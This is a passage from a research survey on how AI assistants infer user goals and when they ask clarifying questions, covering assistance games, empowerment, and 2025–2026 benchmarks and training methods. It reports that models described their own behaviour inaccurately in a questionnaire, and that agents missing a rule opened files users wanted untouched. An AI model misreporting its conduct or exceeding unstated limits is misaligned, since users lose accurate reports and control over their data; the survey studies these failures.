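The Minecraft results don't show that assistance games are better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues had no full RLHF assistant to compare with. RLHF would have required people to judge single actions, more than half of which were movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The assistant that imitated a human helper went through only the equivalent of RLHF's first stage. It also learned from just nine sessions with a human helper, on top of 10,000 simulated sessions of a human building alone, whereas AssistanceZero had about 8 million steps of practice as a helper.

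Planning could also account for some of the gain. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its success doesn't depend on extra computation while it is helping. But the search had already shaped what the network learned. A version without memory of earlier steps built −0.6% of the house, meaning it did slightly more harm than good. This suggests that gathering evidence about the user over time is essential. A more direct test would compare AssistanceZero with a version that plans for only the single most likely house, but none of the reported variants did this.

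### Asking about what the user forgot to show

The Minecraft assistant could only watch its user, but many assistants can also ask questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that learns from demonstrations and then asks its user to choose between pairs of movements. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. A robot that assumes the demonstrations show everything the user cares about will conclude that the user doesn't mind the mug passing close to people.

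Such a mistake takes extra questions to correct. Suppose the demonstrations leave the robot 95% sure that the distance to people doesn't matter, when in fact it does, and that each answer points to the truth four times in five. After three answers pointing the right way, the robot would be only 77% sure that distance matters. If it had started at 50%, one such answer would have brought it to 80%.

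Merker and colleagues therefore adjust the robot's belief before it asks any questions. They use an earlier method to sort the task's features into three groups. The robot keeps what it has learned about features the user demonstrated carefully, discards what it has learned about those the user neglected, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have almost no weight. It then asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. This rule can waste questions on things that make no difference, but here the robot has already ruled out many of them.

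In simulations with a robot arm, this improved the learned behaviour over the standard method by 13% on average after five questions and by 11% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the user had neglected two features. The method depends on sorting the features correctly. When the robot wrongly discarded something the user had taught it well, it performed worse at first and needed questions to catch up.

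The robot can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted belief and these explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants showed no significant preference for receiving them. One participant said they weren't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Similarly, in simulations where the user had neglected only one feature, answers that focused on it helped at first but later made the robot's behaviour worse, because they didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. The study also gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so it tested the questions rather than the whole system.

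### Tracking goals in conversation

In the formal game, θ stays the same and comes from a known set. Conversations are seldom like that. Someone might ask an assistant to buy ingredients for a cake, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then remember that one guest can't eat dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the papers on the off-switch game and inverse reward design.

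Their method is called GOOD, for "goals from open-ended dialogue". After each exchange, a language model proposes sets of goals the user might have and removes those that no longer fit. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets two at a time, judges which is more likely, and records the wins and losses. A set with 3 wins and 1 loss has the same 75% success rate as one with 30 wins and 10 losses, but the second rate is much more reliable because it is based on more comparisons. GOOD treats a set as likely only if its success rate is high enough and the uncertainty about that rate is low enough. The assistant acts on the likely sets and can talk to the user about the others.

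The researchers tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. In each area, at least one version matched or beat assistants that used the whole conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per exchange. GOOD lists its goals in plain language, so a user could read and correct them. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, with language models as judges. *Humility by Design*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, which supported the work, calls the results proof that AI systems can track uncertainty by asking questions, which is more than they show.

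The researchers tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions, treating each possible answer as a goal. When the correct answer was among the candidates, comparing them in pairs identified it every time, while asking a model for the likeliest one succeeded about 60% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, every method was right only about a third of the time. GOOD therefore chooses well among the goals on its list, but like inverse reward design, it can't choose one that is missing.

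### Preferences that don't exist yet

Sometimes the right goal isn't on the list because the user doesn't have it yet. A traveller may realise that they want checked luggage only when they see a fare that includes it. *ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark that tests language models on four kinds of preference, with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied each kind, on a scale from 0 to 1:

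| Kind of preference | How the simulated user behaves | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | Reveals it if asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | Would accept something else, but less happily | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | Names an alternative on learning that it isn't available | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | Forms it when the assistant mentions the relevant feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the user gives some credit for a second choice. The model satisfied every preference in only about a quarter of the shopping tasks and a fifth of the travel tasks. Newer models may do better.

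Triggered preferences are a problem for the theory as well as for the models. A question can't reveal a preference that the user hasn't formed, and an assistant that calculates the value of information over a fixed set of preferences will assign no value to looking for one. To find such a preference, the assistant has to show the user something that might prompt it, such as two fares that differ in what they include. The calculations in earlier sections therefore underestimate the value of suggestions.

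Prompting models to consider their uncertainty didn't help much. In a second condition, the models had to state before every step whether they should raise an unresolved uncertainty with the user. The stronger models behaved much as before, but the weaker ones asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns. Llama 3.1's completion rate on travel tasks fell from 96% to 23%. The researchers conclude that models need training in when to ask, which a later section covers.

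### Preferences that go out of date

An assistant with a memory has the opposite problem, because it may act on a preference that the user no longer has. Its belief should therefore weaken with time, even if it sees no new evidence. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure which of two kinds of flight a user prefers, and that each month there is a 5% chance that this preference switches. After t months the probability is

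p = 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.9^t

Suppose the payoffs are those in the earlier example of asking, holding or booking, and the penalty for a question is 5. At first, the assistant should book straight away. After one month, p has fallen to 0.905, just below the threshold for booking, so the assistant should place a refundable hold. After 13 months, p is about 0.61, and the assistant should ask.

How quickly an assistant should lose confidence in a stored preference depends on the preference. A serious allergy seldom goes away, while a travel budget can change in a week. The assistant should also store when and why the user said something, since "cheap flights only" may have applied to a single trip. Current models seem to rely too much on old information, as Dey and colleagues found in their dialogue study.

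### Users who disagree

An assistant with several users can mistake their disagreement for uncertainty. Suppose a couple share a travel assistant that assumes it has one user. One partner has chosen six direct flights and the other two cheap ones with stops. Using Bayes' rule and the probabilities from the first section, the assistant would be 99% sure that its "user" is direct-minded. It would then book a direct flight for their next holiday together and could treat the second partner's objection as a mistake.

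More evidence can't correct this, because there is no single preference to find. The assistant needs a separate belief about each person. When those beliefs point to different flights, it should tell the couple that the options suit them differently and let them decide. If it chooses a compromise itself, it is deciding how much one partner's comfort matters compared with the other's money, which neither partner's choices reveal. It can still suggest a compromise, such as the $230 flight with one stop, and it can describe the conflict without repeating what one partner told it in private.

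### Helping without working out the goal

Some researchers avoid these inferences altogether. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase the human's empowerment, which is how much the human's actions influence what happens later. They measure it with mutual information:

empowerment = I(human's action; future state | current state)

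Suppose a person is equally likely to go through either of two doors. If the doors lead to different rooms, knowing which door they choose tells an observer where they will end up, and their empowerment is 1 bit. If both doors lead to the same room, their empowerment is 0. With four equally likely doors to four different rooms, it is 2 bits. An assistant can increase the person's empowerment by clearing a blocked doorway, without knowing which room they want to reach.

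Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees the human a certain level of reward, averaged over possible goals. They assume that every state is reachable and that the human's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. In effect, the assistant starts out as uncertain as possible about the human's goal and never becomes more certain. This keeps it from confidently pursuing the wrong goal, but also from learning that this user always wants the same room.

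They tested the method in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a simulated human. In one cramped kitchen, the empowering assistant scored 91, an assistant that acted at random scored 69, and one that inferred the human's reward function scored 39. The empowering assistant also scored highest in two other kitchens. The reward-inferring assistant never did clearly better than the random one, so beating it doesn't show that empowerment would beat a method as strong as AssistanceZero.

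In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. They trained it to complete the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. For each training example, they used the longest stretch of code whose joint probability, as estimated by a language model, stayed above a threshold, which was about 6% in the version that people tried. If five symbols each have a probability of 90%, their joint probability is 59%. A sixth symbol with a probability of 10% would lower it to 5.9%, so the example ends before that symbol.

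Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with an untrained version of the same model that was limited to short suggestions. The trained assistant made 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and 78% said they would enjoy using it more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. They still rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions, and the tasks were all competitive programming problems, but the study shows that a cautious assistant can please users without having any beliefs about reward functions. This assistant relies on uncertainty about what the programmer will type next, and it leaves decisions to them without interrupting to ask.

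This works best when the user stays in control and does part of the work. It suits delegated tasks less well, because someone who asks for a ticket to Lisbon wants the assistant to rule out other options. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example, having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children.

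Widening one person's options can also narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. In the paper's simulated grid worlds, an assistant that helped one user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the set-up. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even with the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

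## Do current assistants notice when a request leaves too much open?

Current assistants often don't notice, or they notice and carry on without asking. An assistant can weigh the value of a question only if it notices that something is missing, and the methods in earlier sections mostly assume that it does. Tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that most leading models seldom ask about gaps in a request. When they do ask, they are only slightly more likely to uncover facts that would change the result than facts that wouldn't.

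### Removing part of a request

In the usual test, researchers take a task with complete instructions, remove a piece of information, and give the rest to an agent (here, a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search). The agent may ask for the missing piece, state an assumption and continue, or continue as if the request were complete. Researchers then score its work against the complete instructions. The same agent also does the task with full instructions, which shows how much of a failure comes from the missing information and how much from the difficulty of the task.

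Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, ran this test on deep research agents, which search for many steps and then write a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out, they first had three junior researchers put questions from their own work to such an agent and rephrase them until the answer was satisfactory. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The most common omission was scope, such as a period or place (45%), followed by a technical term (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks.

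One of those questions was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But some omissions are harmless. When they removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, the answer still got full marks, so asking the user about severity would have wasted their time.

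On the largest of the three benchmarks, with all three kinds of information removed, the agents responded like this:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Their scores fell by 60% to 65%. On the other two benchmarks, Wen and colleagues also checked the citations of two of the agents and found no significant change in how often a cited document supported the claim. A user checking the references would therefore have found no more errors than usual, even though the report answered a different question.

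In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing a gap in the request. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, which would make the comparison unfair to the agents that noticed. A stated assumption also lets the reader spot a wrong assumption at once, a benefit that the quality score doesn't measure.

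### How often newer models ask

Two of those agents are small models, and GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests newer models, which operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. The users left out requirements mostly on tasks where they wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time. None of the other models asked one more than 5% of the time.

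Across all tasks, the models asked 609 questions, of which only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. The agents responded much better to explicit instructions. When a user asked to review something before it was done, they checked with the user in 78% of cases, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

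The test does not clearly show that asking helped. When the researchers compared attempts at the same task, those that included a question scored higher for four models and lower for five. This may be partly because 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task. Attempts with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

Models also differ in what they do when they don't ask. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. In one example, a parent wants to limit a child's tablet use. A Claude model asks which device the child has, while a GPT model gives instructions for several devices. Either response could suit a parent, and neither hides anything. The more worrying difference is whether models state their assumptions. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller ones, told the user what they were assuming,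 while models from Qwen and Google more often didn't. Someone who relies on public transport might book a place to stay based on a travel plan and only then discover that the plan assumes a car.

A user can't find out how a model behaves by asking it. Song and colleagues gave 14 of the models a questionnaire about their typical behaviour. In 91% of the answers, the model reported asking the user questions both before and after its first attempt at a task, but the models actually did this in about 16% of cases.

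### The software around the model

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that decides what the model sees and runs the tools it calls. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses. Each of its 48 tasks had seven versions. One was complete, and the others left the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) either ambiguous or missing. Each agent attempted each version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

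The researchers recorded separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it obeyed the constraints in the complete version:

| Missing information | Finished | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, with answers to its questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
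| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly asked and waited counts as not having finished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. The last column shows this estimate, which is optimistic because one question may not bring out everything that was missing.

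Even so, the estimate shows a large difference between kinds of gap. An agent without a goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but an agent that is missing only a rule finishes the job as usual and may open a file that the user wanted it to leave alone. The score of zero is harsh, since nobody had told the agents the rules they broke. But a real user who forgot to mention a rule would have the same problem, and better detection of incomplete requests might not help, because a request without the rule can look complete. An agent could still avoid some of the harm by asking before it opens anything that looks private.

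How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, largely because of one harness, NullClaw. Averaged over the incomplete versions and the five models, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three harnesses. The best harness also depended on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A company that picks a model because it asks good questions may lose that advantage by running it in a different harness.

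### When the answer arrives

A clarifying question can come too late to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. In more than 6,000 trials, they gave agents 84 tasks with missing information, taken from three benchmarks, and prevented them from asking questions. The researchers supplied the missing information themselves at a fixed point in the work, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON."

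The effect was clearest on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that require software tools. The figures are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing input could be, for example, an unspecified data source.

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way in | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
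| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way in" means the first or second action. An agent that learned the goal at that point did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. When the agent learned it 30% of the way in, three-quarters of the benefit was gone.

Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple bound:

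value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. Suppose an agent spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report, then learns that the user meant the company's fiscal quarters instead of calendar quarters. Nearly all its work depended on the wrong guess, so C(t) is close to 1 and little of the value is left. A missing input affects only the steps that use it, and an agent can sometimes find the right data source by searching.

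Agents that received answers about inputs 90% of the way through a task did worse than agents that received no answer. An ideal planner shouldn't do worse, because it could ignore the answer. The agents may have abandoned usable work, but the difference is about two cases out of 28, so chance could also explain it.

The researchers' results don't generally support their conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On a software repair benchmark, information about the goal raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 even when it came 90% of the way through. On TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, success was so rare that timing made no clear difference. The steep fall for missing goals comes from 18 combinations of task and model on one benchmark. It is good evidence for settling the goal before starting a short task, but weaker evidence about long tasks.

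In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with the first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking more often didn't go with a higher success rate. All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be better at choosing when to ask.

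### Finding the facts that matter

Counting an assistant's questions doesn't show whether they were worth asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with planning problems, for which a computer can calculate exactly how much each missing fact matters. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks, such as scheduling nurses or planning delivery routes. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. A simulated user, called the "operator", knows a few facts about that day that the records don't contain.

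The loss of a plan is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan costs more than the best possible one, up to a maximum of 1. The importance of a fact h is then

Δ(h) = min over plans of max{loss if h is false, loss if h is true}

Δ is the loss that the safest plan still risks if the agent doesn't find out about h. Suppose the shortest route for two vans is 100 km, but one driver may have to be back by 10:00, which that route doesn't allow. The best route that gets the driver back in time is 120 km. The short route risks a loss of 1. The longer one works either way and is at worst 20% longer than necessary, so Δ is 0.2. If the second driver has to be back by 10:40 and the best route already manages that, Δ is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask.

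Δ is similar to the value of information, but it is based on the worst case and needs no probabilities. It depends on what else the agent knows. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a 25-minute limit on passengers' journeys doesn't matter on its own but has a Δ of 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. An agent that judges each question separately would miss the limit's importance.

Tang and colleagues paired many of the decisive facts with look-alikes, such as a second driver's return time, that sound just as important but have a Δ of zero. An agent that works out what its plan depends on should find more of the decisive facts than of the look-alikes. The results for four current models were:

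| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Decisive facts found | Look-alikes found | Last plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

When the agents had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. So they could solve most of the problems, but they didn't find out enough about them when facts were missing. The three models that asked regularly found decisive facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than look-alike facts. Even that small difference disappeared on 17 larger problems with many flights, ships or clients. On those, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and found 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

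The test is harder than ordinary work because the operator answers only questions about a specific person or object. An agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing, whereas a real dispatcher would probably reply that one driver has to leave early. The high failure rates may therefore overstate the problem. But the rule applies equally to decisive facts and look-alikes, so it doesn't explain why the agents hardly distinguished between them.

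The last column shows the results after the operator had rejected a plan up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its share of unworkable plans fell from 98% to 58%. The other three models' shares differed widely at first but were almost equal by the end. A benchmark that scores only the final result would therefore miss most of the difference in how well the models ask questions, as well as the risk to a user who carries out the first plan without checking it.

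### Real and simulated users

In most of these tests a language model plays the user, because hiring people for thousands of conversations would be too expensive. Tang and colleagues checked how realistic this is by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. The participants could see the hidden facts and whether each plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

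If a user supplies the correction unasked, the agent can repair its plan without working out what to ask, so a benchmark with such a user may overrate how well agents recover from mistakes. The effect on final plans was small in this case. With the same agent on the same 22 tasks, 7.6% of final plans were unworkable with people and 6.1% with the simulated user. The simulated user made the agent look worse on first plans, with 48.5% unworkable compared with 32.9% with people. Tang and colleagues therefore built a second simulated user that leaves out the correcting fact about as often as people do, and used it for their main results.

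Their participants were playing a role, and the rules allowed them to answer only specific questions. A dispatcher with vans waiting outside has more reason to explain what is wrong. But simulated users were also unrealistic in other comparisons with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools while talking to a user. The simulated users made the tasks easier, which inflated the agents' success rates. They also always gave positive feedback, whereas people said when they were dissatisfied.

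In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the shopping tasks from the same benchmark with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated users make agents look better than they are on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the user changed success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users differed most from real users who spoke Indian English or African American Vernacular English.

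The errors go in both directions, so nobody can correct benchmark scores by subtracting a fixed amount. Large differences are safer to trust than small ones. In Ask2Decide, agents made far more unworkable first plans when facts were missing, whether they dealt with people or with either simulated user. A difference of a few points between two models could easily disappear with a different user. Simulated users also don't lose patience, so these tests can't show how many questions a real person would tolerate.

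### Noticing, judging and acting

The deep research study counted an agent as not noticing a gap if it didn't mention it, but agents may often notice gaps without saying so. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when they simply had to respond. Supplying relevant documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. Similarly, models in the dialogue study in the first section were much better at picking a cautious reply than at writing one.

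A model can plan to ask a question and then not ask it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that turns requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A request to "rank the products", for instance, doesn't specify whether to rank by sales or price. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 as both the agent and the simulated user, and kept only tasks that the agent could solve once it had all the missing information.

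The agent's accuracy on the first set of tasks rose from 22.8% to 74.3% when it could ask questions. But it asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in an average request, and more than half of its correct answers depended on at least one lucky guess. When the researchers told it to list its questions first, it listed 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3. After a few answers it became confident and started writing the query, without deciding that the remaining questions were unnecessary.

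Forcing the agent to keep asking questions raised its accuracy, from 64.9% when the researchers told it to ask two to 88.9% when they told it to ask ten. But in the longer conversations, only about half of the questions addressed a real ambiguity. Of the rest, an average of 2.9 per request were about things that didn't matter, and the user couldn't answer another 1.8.

Noticing a gap in a request, judging whether it matters and acting on that judgement are separate abilities, and a model that rarely asks questions could lack any of them. Su and Cardie's models noticed ambiguity but didn't act on it. The models in Ask2Decide asked plenty of questions but were bad at judging which facts mattered. A software change may be enough to fix an agent that forgets its own questions, but poor judgement probably calls for better reasoning or training, which the next section covers.

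Li and colleagues tried a change of that kind with PlanPool, a system that keeps the agent's planned questions in a list outside the model. The agent can't submit its query until it has asked or deliberately dropped each one. On the first set of tasks, its questions covered 87.5% of the ambiguities, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary agent, and accuracy rose from 74.3% to 81.3%. On a second set, it also covered many more ambiguities, and the user answered 3.6 questions per request instead of 2.0, but accuracy stayed at 67.1%. However, fewer of the correct answers depended on a lucky guess.

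## How can assistants be trained to ask when it matters?

Developers can train an assistant to ask better questions by rewarding it for how a conversation turns out. Ordinary RLHF mostly rewards it for how a single reply looks, which is probably one reason assistants guess. Several newer methods correct this, and in tests on small models the resulting assistants ask about vague requests far more often. They still ask many needless questions, and it is unclear whether they have learned to track what a user might want or only to recognise the kind of request that calls for a question.

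### Why rating single replies discourages questions

Suppose a user wants a flight to Lisbon on Friday, and an RLHF rater has to compare two replies. One gives an itinerary, and the other asks whether price or time matters more. The rater may prefer the itinerary because it looks finished, and because the rater never sees the better itinerary that the question would lead to.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing the user's answer and how the chatbot uses it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters therefore prefer "complete but presumptuous answers".

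Neither group measured how often raters mark questions down. The dialogue study by Dey and colleagues suggests this is uncommon, since its annotators also compared single replies and rarely chose one that ignored a visible doubt. The problem is probably worse when the request looks complete, because a rater who reads it the same way as the assistant won't notice that there was anything to ask.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they changed what gets rated and trained models on the result. In their method, several users answer each candidate question, see the assistant's next reply, and judge whether they got what they wanted:

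score of a reply = users who end up with the answer they wanted / all users

Suppose ten people ask who won the football final, and six mean American football while four mean soccer. A direct answer about American football scores 0.6. If the assistant asks which sport they mean and then gives nine of them the right answer, the question scores 0.9. If all ten mean the same sport, a good direct answer and a good question both score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, so the method doesn't reward needless questions.

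The researchers simulated the users, using search queries that several people had already answered. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Compared with standard ratings, the new ratings improved the match between the models' answers and the users' by about 5%, and the models' judgement of when to ask by about 3%. The gains are modest, but the researchers changed only how replies are rated.

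An older method is to train a model to imitate examples of good clarifying questions. *Assistance with large language models* describes a version of GPT-3 trained this way to answer clear questions directly and ask about vague ones. This model answered more accurately than a version that couldn't ask. Imitation has had mixed results since, as two of the experiments below show.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

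Lang and colleagues compare entire conversations instead of single replies. In their main experiment, a model playing a teacher learned more from these comparisons than from ratings of each turn. The experiment didn't test clarifying questions, so it supports the general approach more than its use in training assistants to ask them.

*CollabLLM* (2025) applies the same idea to assistants. For each candidate reply, the system simulates the rest of the conversation with a model playing the user, and it rewards the reply for its estimated contribution to the final result. In a simplified version, the reward would be the average score of a few simulated conversations. An itinerary sent straight away might lead to scores of 9, 3 and 3, a reward of 5, because it suits one simulated user and the other two have to start again. A question might lead to scores of 8, 8 and 7, a reward of 7.7.

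On three tasks, including writing documents, *CollabLLM* beat its baselines by 18.5% on task performance and by 46.3% on interactivity, as rated by language models. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Few studies of clarification include such evidence from people, and these results suggest that an assistant that asks more questions can save time overall. However, the training also encourages the assistant to offer suggestions, which may explain part of the improvement.

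Rewarding whole conversations can reinforce pointless questions. If a conversation ends well for other reasons, a pointless question in it earns the same reward as a useful one would.

### Rewarding what the answer reveals

A more precise reward scores each question by how much the user's reply helps. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) does this with a method called CIGAsk. In one example, a user asks for a figure from a company's accounts, but the table lists different values for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for "more context", the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong number. The CIGAsk model asks which period the user means and then gives the right number.

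CIGAsk compares how likely the correct answer looks with and without the user's reply:

IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without the reply)

Here y* is the correct answer, and P is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives it. Suppose a question gets the reply "2019", which raises that probability from 20% to 80%. The question scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A request for more context that leaves the probability at 20% scores 0. CIGAsk limits the score to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so a question can earn at most 0.6. The final answer earns up to 1 for its accuracy.

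The copy that scores the questions has to be frozen because if the model scored its own questions, the scoring standard would change as it learned. When the researchers let the model score its own questions, the accuracy score for the final answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

This reward teaches a model what to ask, but a model that never asks never receives it. That was a real obstacle here, since the researchers had first trained their models to imitate good conversations and the result never asked anything. They therefore added a second reward, which depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

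| | The assistant asks | The assistant doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the assistant thinks a request is ambiguous with probability p. Under this reward alone, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and not asking earns −0.3p, so asking is better when p is above one-third. That threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would waste a minute of the user's time or a month's rent.

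Li and colleagues tested the two rewards separately with a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables:

| Rewards added to answer accuracy | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Decision to ask only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

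The model asks questions mostly because of the signed reward, and the information reward makes those questions more useful. But the full version also asks questions in response to about a quarter of the clear requests. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so the model would ask about roughly 36 of every 100 requests, and 22 of those 36 would be clear.

The same method worked much better when the starting model was Gemma-2-9B. The trained model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, so about one question in six would be needless. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is luck.

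The reward also depends on the simulated user. When the researchers used a very small model for that role, it often contradicted what the user was supposed to want. The assistant then asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests, because good questions no longer reliably earned a reward.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward, based on how likely the user's true goal looks before and after the exchange. A simulated user can also be too helpful under this reward. If it reveals its goal in response to any question, the assistant learns that vague questions are rewarded. Their simulated user therefore gives details only in response to a specific and relevant question.

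Researchers trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles customer service tasks. Without questions, the agent completed 15.4% of the tasks. An untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task and left the success rate about the same, at 14.9%. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task and raised the success rate to 17.8%. When the researchers instead trained the model by rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good, the success rate fell to 13.2%. The differences are small and the test had only 165 tasks, but the last result suggests that questions that look good may not help the agent.

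### Learning what asking is worth

A reward for information about the user's goal can still pay for details that change nothing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, reward the improvement in the result instead:

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

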